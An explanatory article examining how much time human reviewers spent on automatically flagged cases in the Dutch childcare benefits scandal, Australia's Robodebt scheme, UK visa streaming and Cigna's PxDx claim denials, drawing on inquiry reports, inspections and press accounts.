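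In a group-wide stop, dividing the hours worked by the number of people affected gives a misleading measure of how long each person's case was reviewed. If investigators spend 40 hours on an agency with 200 families, the average is 12 minutes per family, even if they never open a family's file. They may have investigated the agency slowly and carefully without anyone reviewing the individual claims.

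The risk model's scores went to the screening team that helped decide which fraud investigations to open, and in three preliminary assessments they helped determine whether an investigation followed. Most of the fraud teams' work, however, began with a suspicion that a person had recorded.

### The fraud signal register

The fraud teams recorded such suspicions in the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV), a register of fraud signals. Tips and reports arrived in a mailbox, and an employee chose which to enter. An FSV entry was therefore usually a human suspicion rather than an automated flag. The accounting firm PwC found no sign that the risk model had put anyone on the register.

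PwC's *Onderzoek effecten FSV Toeslagen* (2021) examined what happened to the 9,084 people whom the benefits directorate registered from 2014 to 2019. The researchers studied 450 cases and extrapolated the results to the whole group. They had to piece each file together from about ten computer systems, because the directorate had no single record of a person's case.

Under the intended procedure, an employee first decided whether a signal deserved investigation. A reviewer then established whether the person was entitled to the benefit, if necessary by asking for documents or contacting a landlord or childcare provider. A second team could consider whether the person had acted with intent or gross negligence only after that review. PwC found that cases in practice followed dozens of routes through the process, many without adequate safeguards.

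In an estimated 250 cases, the office stopped the benefit on the day it registered the person, and PwC found no record of any investigation before registration or by the directorate itself. About 200 of these cases began with a report from outside the tax office. Roughly half the stops came after 2016, although the office's stated policy that year ruled them out.

These cases are the clearest Dutch examples of a decision without meaningful review, but PwC's estimate of 250 among the 9,084 people the directorate registered is rough. In a proportional sample of 450, it would correspond to about a dozen files, and the files were so incomplete that an investigation could have taken place without leaving a trace. DutchNews' *Up to 250,000 names were on tax office’s fraud ‘black list’* (2021), published shortly before PwC's report, said that payments stopped in "many cases" as soon as names went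 on the list, whereas PwC's estimate is about 3 percent of the people registered.

Other failings were more common. About 500 of the some 2,300 people who sent in evidence never received a response. The office stopped benefits for around 500 people without establishing that they were ineligible. Of the roughly 1,200 people it cleared, about 400 stayed on a watchlist, so staff had to check every new claim or change by hand. People stayed on the watchlist for 4.8 years on average. These repeated checks took up staff time and made claimants wait. In about 3,800 cases, handling a change took more than 30 days.

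The fraud teams also seem to have documented their decisions less carefully than the staff who reviewed the risk model's selections. The directorate concluded that about 5,800 people had received benefits they were not entitled to, but PwC found no report explaining the decision in 68 percent of those cases. Among the childcare stops in the 2024 file study, only 1 percent of files lacked a report. The samples differ, but the gap between them is large.

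DutchNews reported that no colleague had checked 70 percent of the adverse decisions. The nearest figure in PwC's final report is the 68 percent without a written report, which is a different measure because a colleague could have checked a decision without writing a report. A written report also does not prove that the check was thorough.

### Staff shortages and the trusted tick

PwC provides stronger evidence of a shortage of second reviewers than of haste. The directorate had only a few specialists who could give fraud files a second review. PwC saw the benefit of their reports, many of which reduced the original finding in the claimant's favour. Because there were so few specialists, other claimants likely missed corrections they would otherwise have received.

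PwC's confidential draft from August 2021, *Effecten Fraude Signaleringsvoorziening op toeslaggerechtigden* (2021), states that one department blindly trusted a tick another had placed in the register, partly because of a lack of capacity. The foreword of the final report does not contain that sentence. PwC warned that the draft could still change materially, so the sentence is weak evidence that staff shortages caused the blind trust.

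Staff could tick a box marked "1x1" when they registered a possible fraud. The tax office's debt collection department took the tick to mean that fraud had been proven, according to Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretarissen van Financiën* (2021). The department then refused to let these people join a debt settlement or repay according to their means. About 1,000 registered people were refused, though PwC could not establish that the tick was the reason in every case.

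Debt collectors were therefore treating a colleague's suspicion much as a rushed reviewer might treat a computer's score. But they may have been following instructions. The draft states that in 2014 the department's written guidance made registration in FSV a reason to refuse debt settlement. An employee who followed that guidance would have refused even with ample time to consider the request. The tax office changed its instructions in March 2020.

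The speed of some decisions also suggests nominal review. In the draft, PwC noted that staff had added about half of the people on the watchlist on the same day they entered them in FSV, and took this as a sign that they had assessed the signals very quickly. According to the final report, staff also applied these measures quickly, and the files seldom explained why they were necessary. The missing reasons are better evidence of nominal review than the dates, which do not show how long staff spent on each decision.

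### What the investigations say about time

None of these findings includes how many minutes a reviewer spent on a file. PwC reports that the office took 117 days on average to deal with a signal, but most of that could have been waiting time. For example, an employee who waited four months for documents might have spent only 20 minutes reading the file.

The parliamentary inquiry of 2020 concluded that parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice and that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. A second inquiry reported in February 2024. *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* lists criticisms of the risk model, including statistically irrelevant indicators, no correction for bias, and the sharing of data and scores that the office had processed unlawfully. These faults concern how the office selected people and used their data,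 and they would remain even if reviewers had unlimited time.

The data protection authority's ruling on the model also concerned nationality. The government's internal audit service, Auditdienst Rijk, found shortcomings in the directorate's record-keeping, which PwC's work confirmed. Poor records affect review time indirectly. If a reviewer has to search ten systems to understand one case, the time allowed may be far too short, even if it would be enough for a single file. But we can't estimate review time from the number of systems without knowing how many of them reviewers opened.

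The Dutch cases provide strong evidence of missing reminders, lost documents and unexplained decisions, and some evidence of too few second reviewers. They provide no evidence that officials reviewed flags in seconds.

### Pressure in the compensation office

The office set up to compensate parents, Uitvoeringsorganisatie Herstel Toeslagen (UHT), later also came under pressure. In February 2023 the television programme Nieuwsuur reported on interviews with dozens of UHT employees, who all wanted to remain anonymous. NL Times' *Dutch government not even close to fixing damage tax office caused* summarises their accounts.

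According to a draft letter to parliament, UHT would need until 2027 to settle all the cases without intervention. State secretary Aukje de Vries wanted to finish by 2025. One employee said the pressure to handle more cases was very high but that nobody explained how to do it.

UHT's employees re-examined decisions the tax office had already made, not automated flags, and a mistake could again deprive a parent of money. Their accounts are useful because they describe a processing target that did not produce quick reviews. Internal procedures slowed the work, and employees were so afraid of making a mistake that cases stalled.

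Staff turnover made the shortage worse. According to confidential management documents cited by Nieuwsuur, more than half of newly trained recruits left within six months. When recruits leave this early, hiring can add far less review time than one would expect from the headcount. If training takes two months, for example, a recruit who leaves after six has handled cases for only four, and the experienced colleagues who did the training have also lost casework time.

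Some employees also thought reviews were becoming stricter. One said the office now mainly looked for reasons to distrust the parents' stories, and that this made the process even slower. The interviews may overrepresent people who were unhappy with the office, and they include no figures for cases per day or time per case.

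## Australia's Robodebt compliance officers, 2015–2019

Before 2015, Australia limited its checks on welfare payments in much the same way as the Dutch tax office. The Department of Human Services, which ran the payment agency Centrelink, compared the income recipients had declared with the pay their employers had reported to the Australian Taxation Office. Its compliance officers then reviewed about 20,000 files a year, those with the largest discrepancies and the highest likelihood of overpayment.

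From September 2016 the department sent out about 20,000 notices a week under a scheme that became known as Robodebt. Recipients had to disprove a discrepancy themselves. If they did not, the scheme calculated a debt from an estimate of their income. In November 2019 the government stopped raising debts solely on this basis, and it later refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of $1.751 billion. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces the overview that gives these figures, which comes from a royal commission, a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes.

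### What officers did before Robodebt

Under the old practice, an officer read the file and contacted the recipient to see whether the discrepancy had a simple explanation. If the discrepancy remained, the officer required the employer to give more specific pay details. The department might raise a debt only after these steps. Officers sometimes averaged a recipient's income over a period, but only in limited circumstances and often after the recipient agreed that the average matched what they had earned.

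This review was meaningful, at least in its design, because the officer could get the evidence needed to find that a flag was wrong. It is less certain how thorough the reviews were in practice, because the commission's overview doesn't give the minutes spent on each case or the reviews' error rate.

Robodebt's planners wanted to review 866,857 discrepancies from the three financial years to June 2013. Officers working at the old rate would have needed about 43 years, but the department could cover them all in about 43 weeks by sending 20,000 notices a week. The planners assumed gross savings of $1.1 billion, or roughly $1,270 per review.

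The commission thought this plan ignored the fact that a discrepancy does not necessarily mean an overpayment, and that officers had probably already found most of the overpaid money by reviewing the 20,000 strongest cases from each year. Most of the remaining flags were therefore weaker, and to avoid false accusations, an agency has to check weak flags more carefully than strong ones.

The department planned to reduce its checks, expecting most cases to run entirely online with as little staff involvement as possible. The commission called this critical to the predicted savings. Letters to recipients left out the compliance division's phone number so that people would have to respond online, and officers had instructions to send callers back to the website. Some notices concerned wages from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six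 months.

### How income averaging created debts

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), which examined six people whom the royal commission had referred for possible corruption, describes how the department calculated debts. The department spread a person's pay for the financial year evenly over the fortnights, compared this average with what the person had declared for each fortnight, and invited the person to explain any difference. If the person gave no explanation, or one that did not account for the difference, the department demanded repayment.

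Suppose a man earned $1,000 a fortnight from July to December, lost his job, and claimed benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights of the financial year. He correctly declared no income while on benefits. Averaging spreads the $13,000 on his tax record across all 26 fortnights of the year, at $500 each. If his benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar he earns above $100 a fortnight (an invented rule), he appears to have been overpaid $200 in each of the 13 fortnights he claimed. The apparent debt is $2,600, or $2,860 with a 10 percent penalty, although he owes nothing.

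The result depended on the employment dates the employer reported. If the employer had reported that the man worked from July to December, averaging would have assigned $1,000 to each fortnight he worked and nothing to the others, and no debt would have appeared. But employers did not have to give dates more precise than the financial year, and many reported the whole year. Michigan's income spreading had the same flaw, though it spread wages over only 13 weeks.

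Even people who replied could have their income averaged. Some logged on and confirmed the employer's name and the yearly total because both were correct. The website did not warn them that the system would then average the total and use the result against them.

Others never replied; in pilots in 2015, only about 40 percent of recipients made contact. The department wrote to the last address it held, or to an online account that former recipients might no longer check. By 27 January 2017, it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76 percent of those who had been through the online system. This percentage shows how often the department raised a debt without establishing what the person had earned while on benefits. It is not an error rate, since some of these people may have owed money.

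### The phases of the scheme

The amount of work officers did changed several times between 2015 and 2019. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Part A* lists a manual programme and three later versions, and the Law Council of Australia's *Centrelink's Compliance Program* dates the online versions.

| Phase | Dates | What officers did |
|---|---|---|
| Manual compliance intervention | From July 2015 | Handled cases by hand, but used tax office data to raise a debt if nobody replied |
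| Online Compliance Intervention | From July 2016, at full scale from September | Little in most cases, because the system calculated the debt |
| Employment Income Confirmation | February 2017 to August 2018 | Returned in large numbers, many on short contracts |
| Check and Update Past Income | August 2018 to November 2019 | Dealt with reviews that recipients could also complete online |

The manual phase is useful evidence that putting a person in charge of each case did not restore the old check. Under the new rule, an officer who handled a case in 2015 could raise a debt from the tax office's figures if the recipient did not respond, without the employer's confirmation that the old practice required.

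The department then automated the process without properly evaluating the manual phase. It went from around 1,000 recipients in the last part of its limited release to 20,000 notices a week. The system sometimes deleted income that people had declared, or counted the same wages twice because it failed to match two versions of an employer's name. Compliance officers also struggled with the system.

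Tenille Collins, a former director in the department, told the royal commission that in December 2016 she switched off automatic debt raising for people who had not responded. She cited her own misgivings, and the commission also heard that media pressure contributed. She believed the system went back to averaging their income some months later. According to the anti-corruption investigation, the scheme paused in January 2017 and resumed after April, whereas the Law Council says the next version started in February. These dates may refer to different parts of the process, but they make it hard to compare results before and after the pause.

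Officers returned because the website had failed. According to the overview in Tasmanian Times, the department had to bring in many people on short-term contracts or through labour hire firms to cope with enquiries. It did not hire them to restore the old practice of checking each discrepancy with the employer, so the extra staff did not necessarily make the checks better.

### Performance figures in the manual phase

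A former compliance officer who worked for the department from May to December 2015 described the pressure on staff during the manual phase. He gave evidence in March 2023 under the pseudonym Craig Simpson. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Day 41 − Hearing Block 4, 3 March 2023* (2023) lists his signed statement and employment history among its exhibits.

Simpson said a spreadsheet in the office ranked officers by the calls they made and the debts they raised. He called this a "total obsession" with numbers. Managers did not tell staff what the performance indicators were, only whether they were meeting them. He and his colleagues noticed early on that some debts were based on invalid assumptions about income. When they pointed this out, managers replied that the officers' job was to carry out the policy, not question it.

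Simpson's evidence supports two explanations of poor review. Ranking officers by debts raised pushes them to work quickly, and the managers' reply would have stopped an officer from rejecting a debt even when there was enough time to review it. Simpson did not say how much time he had for each case.

He was only one witness, and he had left the job disillusioned after about six months, so his account may be harsher than that of colleagues who stayed. But it fits with what others said. Macdonald (2023), in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*, notes that anonymous public servants throughout the report felt silenced when they voiced concerns. The Canberra Times described how a frontline officer named Taylor tried to raise the alarm in January 2017. She told the commission that nobody had taken her concerns seriously.

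### Three finalisations a day

More specific claims about targets emerged in 2019, when six former contract officers spoke to the press. YourLifeChoices' *Robo-debt whistleblowers lift the lid on the controversial scheme* summarises their accounts. One officer said team leaders wanted at least 15 debts a week from each person. Another said the requirement was three finalisations a day and 15 a week.

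The difference matters because a finalisation is a completed review, whether or not it produced a debt. Clearing a person therefore counts towards a target of 15 finalisations but not towards a target of 15 debts. The two accounts may describe different teams, or one of the officers may have used "debts" loosely to mean reviews.

The officers agreed that missing their targets had consequences. At daily meetings, team leaders named people who had finished too few cases. They sent slow workers for retraining, and those who still missed the targets effectively lost their jobs. A photograph from one office showed a whiteboard listing staff names, how many debts each person had closed and how long they had taken.

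One officer said that when something in a case did not add up, she took it to her team leader. She believed that some colleagues under the same pressure would decide that a doubtful case looked okay and send it off, because they needed the job. If she was right, their reviews were nominal.

An officer also said that she had only 40 seconds between calls to write up her notes. That time was for the notes alone, not for reviewing the case. Another officer said she had failed quality checks partly because her conversations went on too long.

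The department denied setting such targets. Its spokesman, Hank Jongen, said that staff did not have to finalise a prescribed number of reviews each week and that the press had misrepresented the whiteboard. He said that the labour hire firms, not the department, put their employees on performance recovery plans. The department gave a slightly different account in a submission to a Senate inquiry. It said that staff received regular coaching and would set "aspirational targets" for finalising reviews but had no targets for raising debts, according to The New Daily's *Centrelink plans 1.6 million robo-debt reviews*.

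The department accepted that finalisation targets existed, so the remaining dispute was whether staff had to meet them. A permanent official might be able to treat an aspirational target as optional, but a contractor whose employer can end the job has much less freedom to do so. Crikey found a job advertisement for debt recovery officers that required applicants to reach daily targets. The recruitment firm, Chandler Macleod, had a $226 million labour hire contract with the department in 2017–18. The firm would not confirm that the advertisement was for work at the department, but an almost identical one named the department as the employer.

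### What 2 minutes meant

The targets belonged to a management system called BOOST, which the department had introduced on consultants' advice. A leaked guide to BOOST reportedly allowed officers as little as 2 minutes for a task using tax office data and 10 minutes for one using payslips. It also reportedly described finalisations as the critical measure.

If officers had to finish three reviews a day, the 2 minutes must have covered only one step in a review, such as entering a person's income. Six hours of casework a day would allow two hours for each review. At 2 minutes per review, an officer could have finished 180 a day, and managers would not have shamed her for finishing two instead of three.

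An officer's incentive to use tax office data comes from how her manager counts the work. If only finalisations count, a review based on averaged income earns the same credit as one based on payslips and leaves more time for the next case. The time standards alone do not create this incentive. Entering one yearly total is quicker than entering a stack of payslips, but a manager who allows five times as long for the payslips has accounted for the difference. If each completed task earned the officer its standard number of minutes, she would gain nothing by choosing the quicker method.

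This incentive was stronger the more often the task came up. An officer who completed three reviews a day, with one such task in each, would save 24 minutes a day by using tax office data. If each recipient had worked for five employers and each employer needed a separate entry, the officer would save 40 minutes per review, or two hours a day. Both examples are hypothetical because the reported figures do not include the number of these tasks in a typical review.

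Obtaining the payslips probably mattered more than entering them. An officer who asked an employer for pay records might wait weeks for an answer, and until then the case would not count towards her quota of 15. According to The New Daily, the department found that about 30 percent of people did not engage with a review and another 30 percent started but did not finish. An officer could finalise these cases quickly by using the tax office's figures or slowly by pursuing the employer. Dutch reviewers faced a similar choice when claimants did not answer, and usually sent no reminder.

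Two hours per case is also an average that includes phone calls, notes and failed attempts to reach people. It might be enough for someone with one employer and a full set of payslips, but too short for someone with six casual jobs. The target therefore does not show that officers lacked time. The better evidence is statements from a small number of former officers that they or their colleagues cut corners.

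The exhibits in the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Day 31 − Hearing Block 3, 3 February 2023* (2023) include a BOOST framework, several reviews of BOOST and an earlier pilot, a productivity review from July 2018 and a document called "Human Intervention Rules". The documents came from the consultancy PwC, which the department had engaged in 2017 to fix operational problems. They are a likely place to find measured times per review.

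### Budget targets and staff numbers

Pressure to finish reviews also came from the federal budget. Karen Harfield, the department's former general manager for customer compliance, testified to the royal commission in December 2022. The New Daily's *Top staff resistant to robodebt overhaul* (2022) reports that she had realised by about September 2016 that the department was averaging the income of more people than it had intended. She said senior staff resisted an overhaul because the budget targets required more reviews.

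Harfield gave evidence of a target for the whole programme, not a quota for each officer. The department first tried to meet the target by automating, and hired people when that failed. If there were then too few staff to complete the promised number of reviews, team leaders would have had a reason to demand more from each officer, but Harfield did not say this happened.

In 2019 the department still projected 500,000 reviews for the 2019–20 financial year and 550,000 in each of the following two. At three finalisations a day on 220 working days, an officer completes 660 reviews a year, so 500,000 reviews would take about 760 officers. At the same rate, the 20,000 reviews a year before Robodebt would take about 30 officers, and 20,000 a week would take nearly 1,600. These estimates assume that officers worked at the 2019 pace throughout and handled every review, although recipients completed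 some online without much help. Even so, they show that the original plan could not have relied on officers without a very large increase in staff.

The department expected the programme to cost more than $500 million over three years and to bring in $2 billion. That is over $310 in costs and about $1,250 in benefit for each review. The $310 would pay for hours of an officer's time, though it also had to cover computer systems, letters and debt collection. The benefit per review is close to the $1,270 that the government had assumed in 2015. The commission later concluded that the original plan had overestimated both the number of debts and their average size.

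Critics blamed staff cuts for the removal of people from the process. At a Senate hearing, Jason McNamara, a general manager in the department, rejected this and said the opposite was true in compliance (The Canberra Times, *DHS resists calls to restore staff to robo debt program in Senate*). Both could be partly right. If the department had doubled the number of compliance officers while notices rose from 20,000 a year to 20,000 a week, it would still have had about 96 percent fewer officers per notice. The rise in notices could therefore explain why so few people got a proper review, even without staff cuts.

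McNamara also pointed to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against federal agencies and had found in April 2017 that the system raised accurate debts based on the information available. But if a yearly total is the only information available, the system can calculate correctly and still produce a debt that nobody owes.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission found, on the balance of probabilities, that Serena Wilson, then a senior official in the Department of Social Services, engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman during that investigation. It concluded that there was not enough admissible evidence to refer her to prosecutors. The royal commission's allegations against her concerned legal advice on averaging, not whether reviewers had enough staff or time, but they make the Ombudsman's 2017 report a poor basis for claiming that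 the debts were sound.

Later inquiries contain little new information about time per case. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's submission to the Senate, *Inquiry into Centrelinks compliance program*, reported 10,300 complaints across all of Centrelink's work in 2018–19, with delays and debts among the main themes. The Senate began this inquiry in July 2019 and postponed the final report six times, eventually to May 2022, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Centrelink's compliance program*. By then the government had ended averaging and was refunding debts.

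### What the royal commission concluded about staff

The commission found that the department had designed the scheme to save money by reducing contact with officers, that the website failed, and that large numbers of temporary staff had to deal with the consequences. It based these findings on documents and many witnesses. Individual witnesses also said that officers were ranked in 2015 and that an overhaul was resisted because of budget targets, but the overview does not adopt either account as a finding.

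None of the 57 recommendations made by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) addresses individual targets, limits caseloads, sets a minimum time for a review or restricts the use of labour hire. The commission recommended that Services Australia, the department's successor, consult frontline staff on new programmes, respond to their feedback and employ more social workers. It also recommended that senior managers spend some time in frontline jobs. Two recommendations would make officials document the assumptions behind promised savings, which could prevent another budget target that staff can't meet without cutting corners. The commission also called for a consistent legal framework for automated decisions.

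The targets may have caused harm even though the commission did not discuss them. It had found the method of calculating debts unlawful, so it had less reason to ask whether officers applied that method too quickly.

### Would more time have helped?

No officer reviewed most debts in the online phase, so a lack of time cannot explain the mistakes in them. In the manual phase, an officer handled the case but could raise a debt based only on a yearly income total and the recipient's failure to respond. Simpson's managers had made it clear that questioning this was not his role. As under Michigan's fraud rules, more time with the same file would not have changed the outcome.

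The Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, concluded in September 2019 that averaged tax data could not prove a debt without further evidence that the person had earned a steady income over exactly the period in question. The Federal Court made a similar declaration later that year. Officers could not get this evidence from the averages, however carefully they reviewed them.

Officers could often have obtained evidence of a recipient's income elsewhere, as they had from employers before 2015, but this took time. When a tribunal set aside a debt because it rested on averaging, the department followed the tribunal's directions and sought other evidence in that case, but kept averaging in others. In 2019 a recipient named Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court. Government lawyers told the department that it could use other evidence to recalculate the debt as zero,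 and it chose to do so. Such checks would have exposed wrong debts, but the scheme's savings depended on not doing them for hundreds of thousands of people.

A shortage of staff time helps to explain why the department adopted averaging, and averaging explains most of the wrong debts. Separately, overworked officers may have missed errors they would otherwise have caught. This is most plausible in the later phases, when officers could use either payslips or the tax office's figures and had a weekly target to meet.

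No published count shows how often this happened. If the whiteboard is typical, the department recorded how many cases each officer closed and how long they took. It could have checked whether the fastest officers relied on averaged income more than the slowest did, then rechecked a sample of each group's cases against payslips.

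## Recorded review times of visa officers and insurance doctors, 2015–2023

Most of the evidence about Robodebt's targets came from former officers and a leaked guide. Two organisations outside welfare kept better records. The UK's visa service gave an inspector its daily targets and average output, which work out at several minutes per application. The US health insurer Cigna kept a monthly scorecard of the claims each of its doctors handled, which works out at about a second per claim.

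### How the visa tool rated applications

In 2015, UK Visas and Immigration, part of the Home Office (the interior ministry), began using an automated "streaming tool". An assistant entered an applicant's details, and the tool rated the application green for low risk, amber for medium or red for high. An entry clearance officer then decided whether to grant the visa. For amber and red applications, staff might also verify documents, phone an employer or interview a sponsor in the UK.

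David Bolt, the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, inspected the decision centres in Croydon and Istanbul between November 2016 and March 2017. *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul* (Bolt, 2017) describes a tool that worked through a series of yes/no questions. *An inspection of the Home Office's Network Consolidation Programme* (Bolt, 2020) describes a later version, a database that scored factors such as nationality, age, occupation and travel history. Every applicant received a rating, so a red rating is the closest equivalent of a fraud flag.

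### Daily targets in minutes

Managers set daily targets, which varied by rating, for how many visit visa applications a fully trained officer should decide. They called these "benchmarks" and later "daily expectations". The minutes in brackets assume a 7-hour working day.

| Rating | Croydon, 2016–17 | Istanbul, 2016–17 | Croydon, 2018–19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super green (lowest risk) | not used | 100 (4.2 min) | not used |
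| Green | 75 (5.6 min) | 70 (6.0 min) | 54 (7.8 min) |
| Amber | 35 (12.0 min) | 35 (12.0 min) | 27 (15.6 min) |
| Red | 25 (16.8 min) | 30 (14.0 min) | 22.5 (18.7 min) |

A seven-hour working day is consistent with Bolt's conversion of 137 decisions a day into just over three minutes each. If officers had only six hours a day for casework, each figure would be a seventh lower.

In 2016–17, Croydon's targets allowed three times as long for a red application as for a green one, and the rating set this time before an officer opened the application. If the tool gave a green rating to someone with complicated finances, the officer had less than six minutes to discover this without falling behind. An officer who spent 20 minutes on one hard case still had 5.4 minutes for each of the other 74. An officer with ten such cases would have had about 3.4 minutes for each of the rest.

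Managers could set review times without tying them to the rating. For settlement applications, which came from people who wanted to live in the UK, both offices had a single benchmark of 12 a day, or 35 minutes each, whatever the rating.

### Three minutes per decision in Istanbul

The visa service also reported how many visit applications its officers actually decided. In Istanbul, the average rose from 92 per officer per day in June 2016 to 117 in October, while the total days officers worked fell from 321 to 207. In September, officers worked 159 days in total, but fewer applications arrived and the average was 72. The time per decision thus depended on both staffing and demand.

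In November the Istanbul average reached 137, well above the benchmark even for super green applications. Bolt wrote that three minutes left even an experienced officer little time to consider the evidence carefully, especially in amber and red cases. Senior managers told his inspectors that they had borrowed some decision makers and that some staff may have worked slightly longer days. If the calculation left out those extra hours, the true average review time was longer than three minutes.

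The figure of three minutes per decision comes from dividing a working day by the number of decisions; nobody timed the officers. Bolt could not say with confidence whether the benchmarks were appropriate.

### Speed and quality compared

If haste were the main cause of poor work, Istanbul should have done worse than Croydon. The inspectors' samples mostly show the opposite.

| Measure | Croydon | Istanbul |
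|---|---|---|
| Visit decisions per officer per day, monthly averages, August–October 2016 | 34 to 59 | 72 to 117 |
| Granted visit visas with incomplete or generic notes | 25 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Unsatisfactory refusal notices | 44 of 129 | 27 of 127 |
| Decisions inspectors could not confirm as reasonable from the documents kept | 41 of 205 | 40 of 204 |

Croydon had only two or three of its eight manager posts filled in those months, so officers received little feedback on their mistakes. Staff also said that local instructions required them to paste a standard text into their notes. Croydon's officers did their own photocopying, with no time allowed for it in their benchmarks, while locally hired staff helped with this in Istanbul. An officer who skipped the photocopying had more time to decide cases but left less evidence for anyone checking the decision.

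The comparison is rough because the two offices handled applications from different countries. Most of these measures also cover how decisions were recorded, and a badly documented decision can still be correct.

Inspectors disputed 30 of the 409 decisions they sampled. The visa service revoked seven of these, agreed to reassess another seven, accepted that two were of poor quality and stood by the other 14. Because the inspectors deliberately sampled many refusals, these numbers do not give an error rate for all applications.

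One disputed refusal concerned a delivery driver living in Israel, whose employer had offered 700 staff and relatives a trip to the UK. The officer refused him partly because nothing showed that his income was as he had stated. The visa service had already contacted the employer, who had confirmed everything, but the officer disregarded this. By the time the service reversed the refusal, the driver had missed the trip.

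### Whether officers followed the rating

Bolt worried that the tool could become "a de facto decision-making tool" through confirmation bias, in which officers look for evidence that fits the rating and overlook evidence against it. Demanding targets might make this worse.

In January and February 2017, Croydon granted 96 percent of green visit applications, 81 percent of amber and 49 percent of red. Officers therefore did not refuse red applications automatically. It is harder to tell whether they reviewed green applications carefully, because careful officers would also grant nearly all of them if the tool had correctly identified low-risk applicants.

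The checking rules made it easier to agree with the tool. Officers needed a manager's approval to grant a red application, and managers also checked refusals of green ones, but granting a green application did not require this second check. Croydon's officers departed from the rating more than 3,600 times in those two months. If its five managers had reviewed all of these decisions, each would have had about 17 a day on top of their other work.

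In its response, the Home Office rejected the recommendation on confirmation bias. It denied that the rating determined decisions and said officers had to assess every application against the immigration rules. It added that a new checking system, introduced in April 2017, included daily random checks that would cover granted green applications. The response did not discuss the daily benchmarks or the three minutes per decision, so it does not establish whether officers had time to make the required assessments.

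During the later inspection, managers at Croydon told Bolt that they were granting 99.5 percent of green and 55 percent of red visit applications from Africa. He was satisfied that officers assessed red applications individually, but less sure about green ones because of the daily targets and limited checks. Staff at all four offices he visited felt that, because of the workload, managers were reluctant to let them postpone a decision for further checks.

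A rushed review of a green application usually favours the applicant, since the likely mistake is granting a visa that the officer should have refused. Officers spent the most time on red applications, but they also had reason to expect a problem with them.

### The end of the tool and the targets that followed

In 2020 the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants (JCWI), a charity, and the digital rights group Foxglove challenged the tool in court. According to Monckton Chambers (2020), whose barristers represented JCWI, the charity argued that using nationality was racial discrimination, that past refusals helped keep nationalities on a list of those considered suspect, and that the tool encouraged confirmation bias.

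The Home Office replied on 3 August that it would stop using the tool while it redesigned the process (Statewatch, 2020). Its lawyers said this did not mean that it accepted the allegations (The Next Web, 2020). The Home Office suspended the tool before a hearing, so the court did not rule on any of these arguments.

The Home Office replaced the colour categories with two new ones, complex and non-complex. Neal, Bolt's successor, reports in *An inspection of visit visa operations* (2023) targets of 40 to 50 non-complex or 25 complex applications a day. In a 7-hour day, that allows about 8 to 10 minutes for a non-complex application and 17 for a complex one. An application's category therefore still determined how much time an officer had to review it.

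The new targets also discouraged officers from asking for help. Junior officers could refer non-complex cases they found too difficult to a senior colleague, but those cases then did not count towards their daily figure. Even so, officers referred about one in seven of the non-complex applications received on 1 November 2022 to senior colleagues.

Some of the haste had moved to an earlier stage, where the staff who entered applications into the new tool had targets of 50 a day in Liverpool and 70 in Croydon. One told inspectors, "We are not reading the information – we are just looking for trigger words". Officers complained that data-entry mistakes put applications in the wrong category, though the inspectors found only one such error in a sample of 100.

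One manager preferred the new system because under the old one "red was refuse and green was issue". This is an exaggeration for red applications, since officers had granted about half of them.

### Batch denials at Cigna

In March 2023, the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported much shorter reviews in the United States, where doctors at Cigna rejected claims using a system called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis.

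Insurance rules in many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it for medical reasons. At Cigna, a nurse normally screened the claim before a doctor, called a medical director, reviewed it. Rejecting a claim this way could cost a few hundred dollars, so it was often cheaper to pay small claims without reviewing them.

Cigna used a system called PxDx to reject claims at low cost. The company listed which tests and treatments it accepted for each illness, and a computer flagged claims that did not match. Medical directors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. According to one former Cigna doctor, signing a batch of 50 took about ten seconds.

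A 2014 presentation shows that Cigna was considering adding a test for nerve damage to the list. The company expected to deny more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denied claim. A conventional review would have cost more than that, so the savings depended on doctors spending almost no time on each claim.

### The 1.2-second average

According to internal documents cited by ProPublica, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. ProPublica does not explain how the average was calculated. The former doctor's estimate of ten seconds for a batch of 50 works out to 0.2 seconds per claim, which is lower than the average in the documents.

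The scorecard provides a separate check. It lists 121,000 claims for one medical director, Cheryl Dopke, in January and February 2022. If she had worked 8 hours on each of the 41 weekdays in those months and done nothing else, she would have had less than 10 seconds per claim. Two colleagues handled more than 80,000 and 63,000 claims, which would have left them at most about 15 and 19 seconds per claim on the same schedule. These estimates depend on former Cigna doctors being right that the scorecard counts denials. Cigna did not answer detailed questions about the numbers.

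The 1.2-second average is best read as the time taken per denial signed. A doctor who signs 50 denials at once does not look at each for 1.2 seconds, and may not look at any of them.

### Cigna's defence and the lawsuit

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created PxDx to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and disputed that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It also said the reviews took place after treatment, so they did not deny anyone care. The company repeatedly declined to give further details.

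Alan Muney, the former pediatrician whose team built the system, contradicted the claim that doctors examined the cases. "The PXDX stuff is not reviewed by a doc or nurse," he told ProPublica. He defended the design, saying it stopped payment for unneeded care and left patients free to appeal. He said that requiring doctors to review each rejection would mean hiring many more doctors. Checking 300,000 claims for five minutes each would have taken 25,000 hours, the work of about 76 full-time doctors over two months.

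Appeals were a weak safeguard, since Cigna estimated that only 5 percent of people would appeal. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed after Cigna refused to pay $350 for a vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although the test was meant to find out whether he had one. An outside reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test. The case shows that a second review of the records can also be wrong. Neither it nor the scorecard shows how many of the 300,000 denials were wrong.

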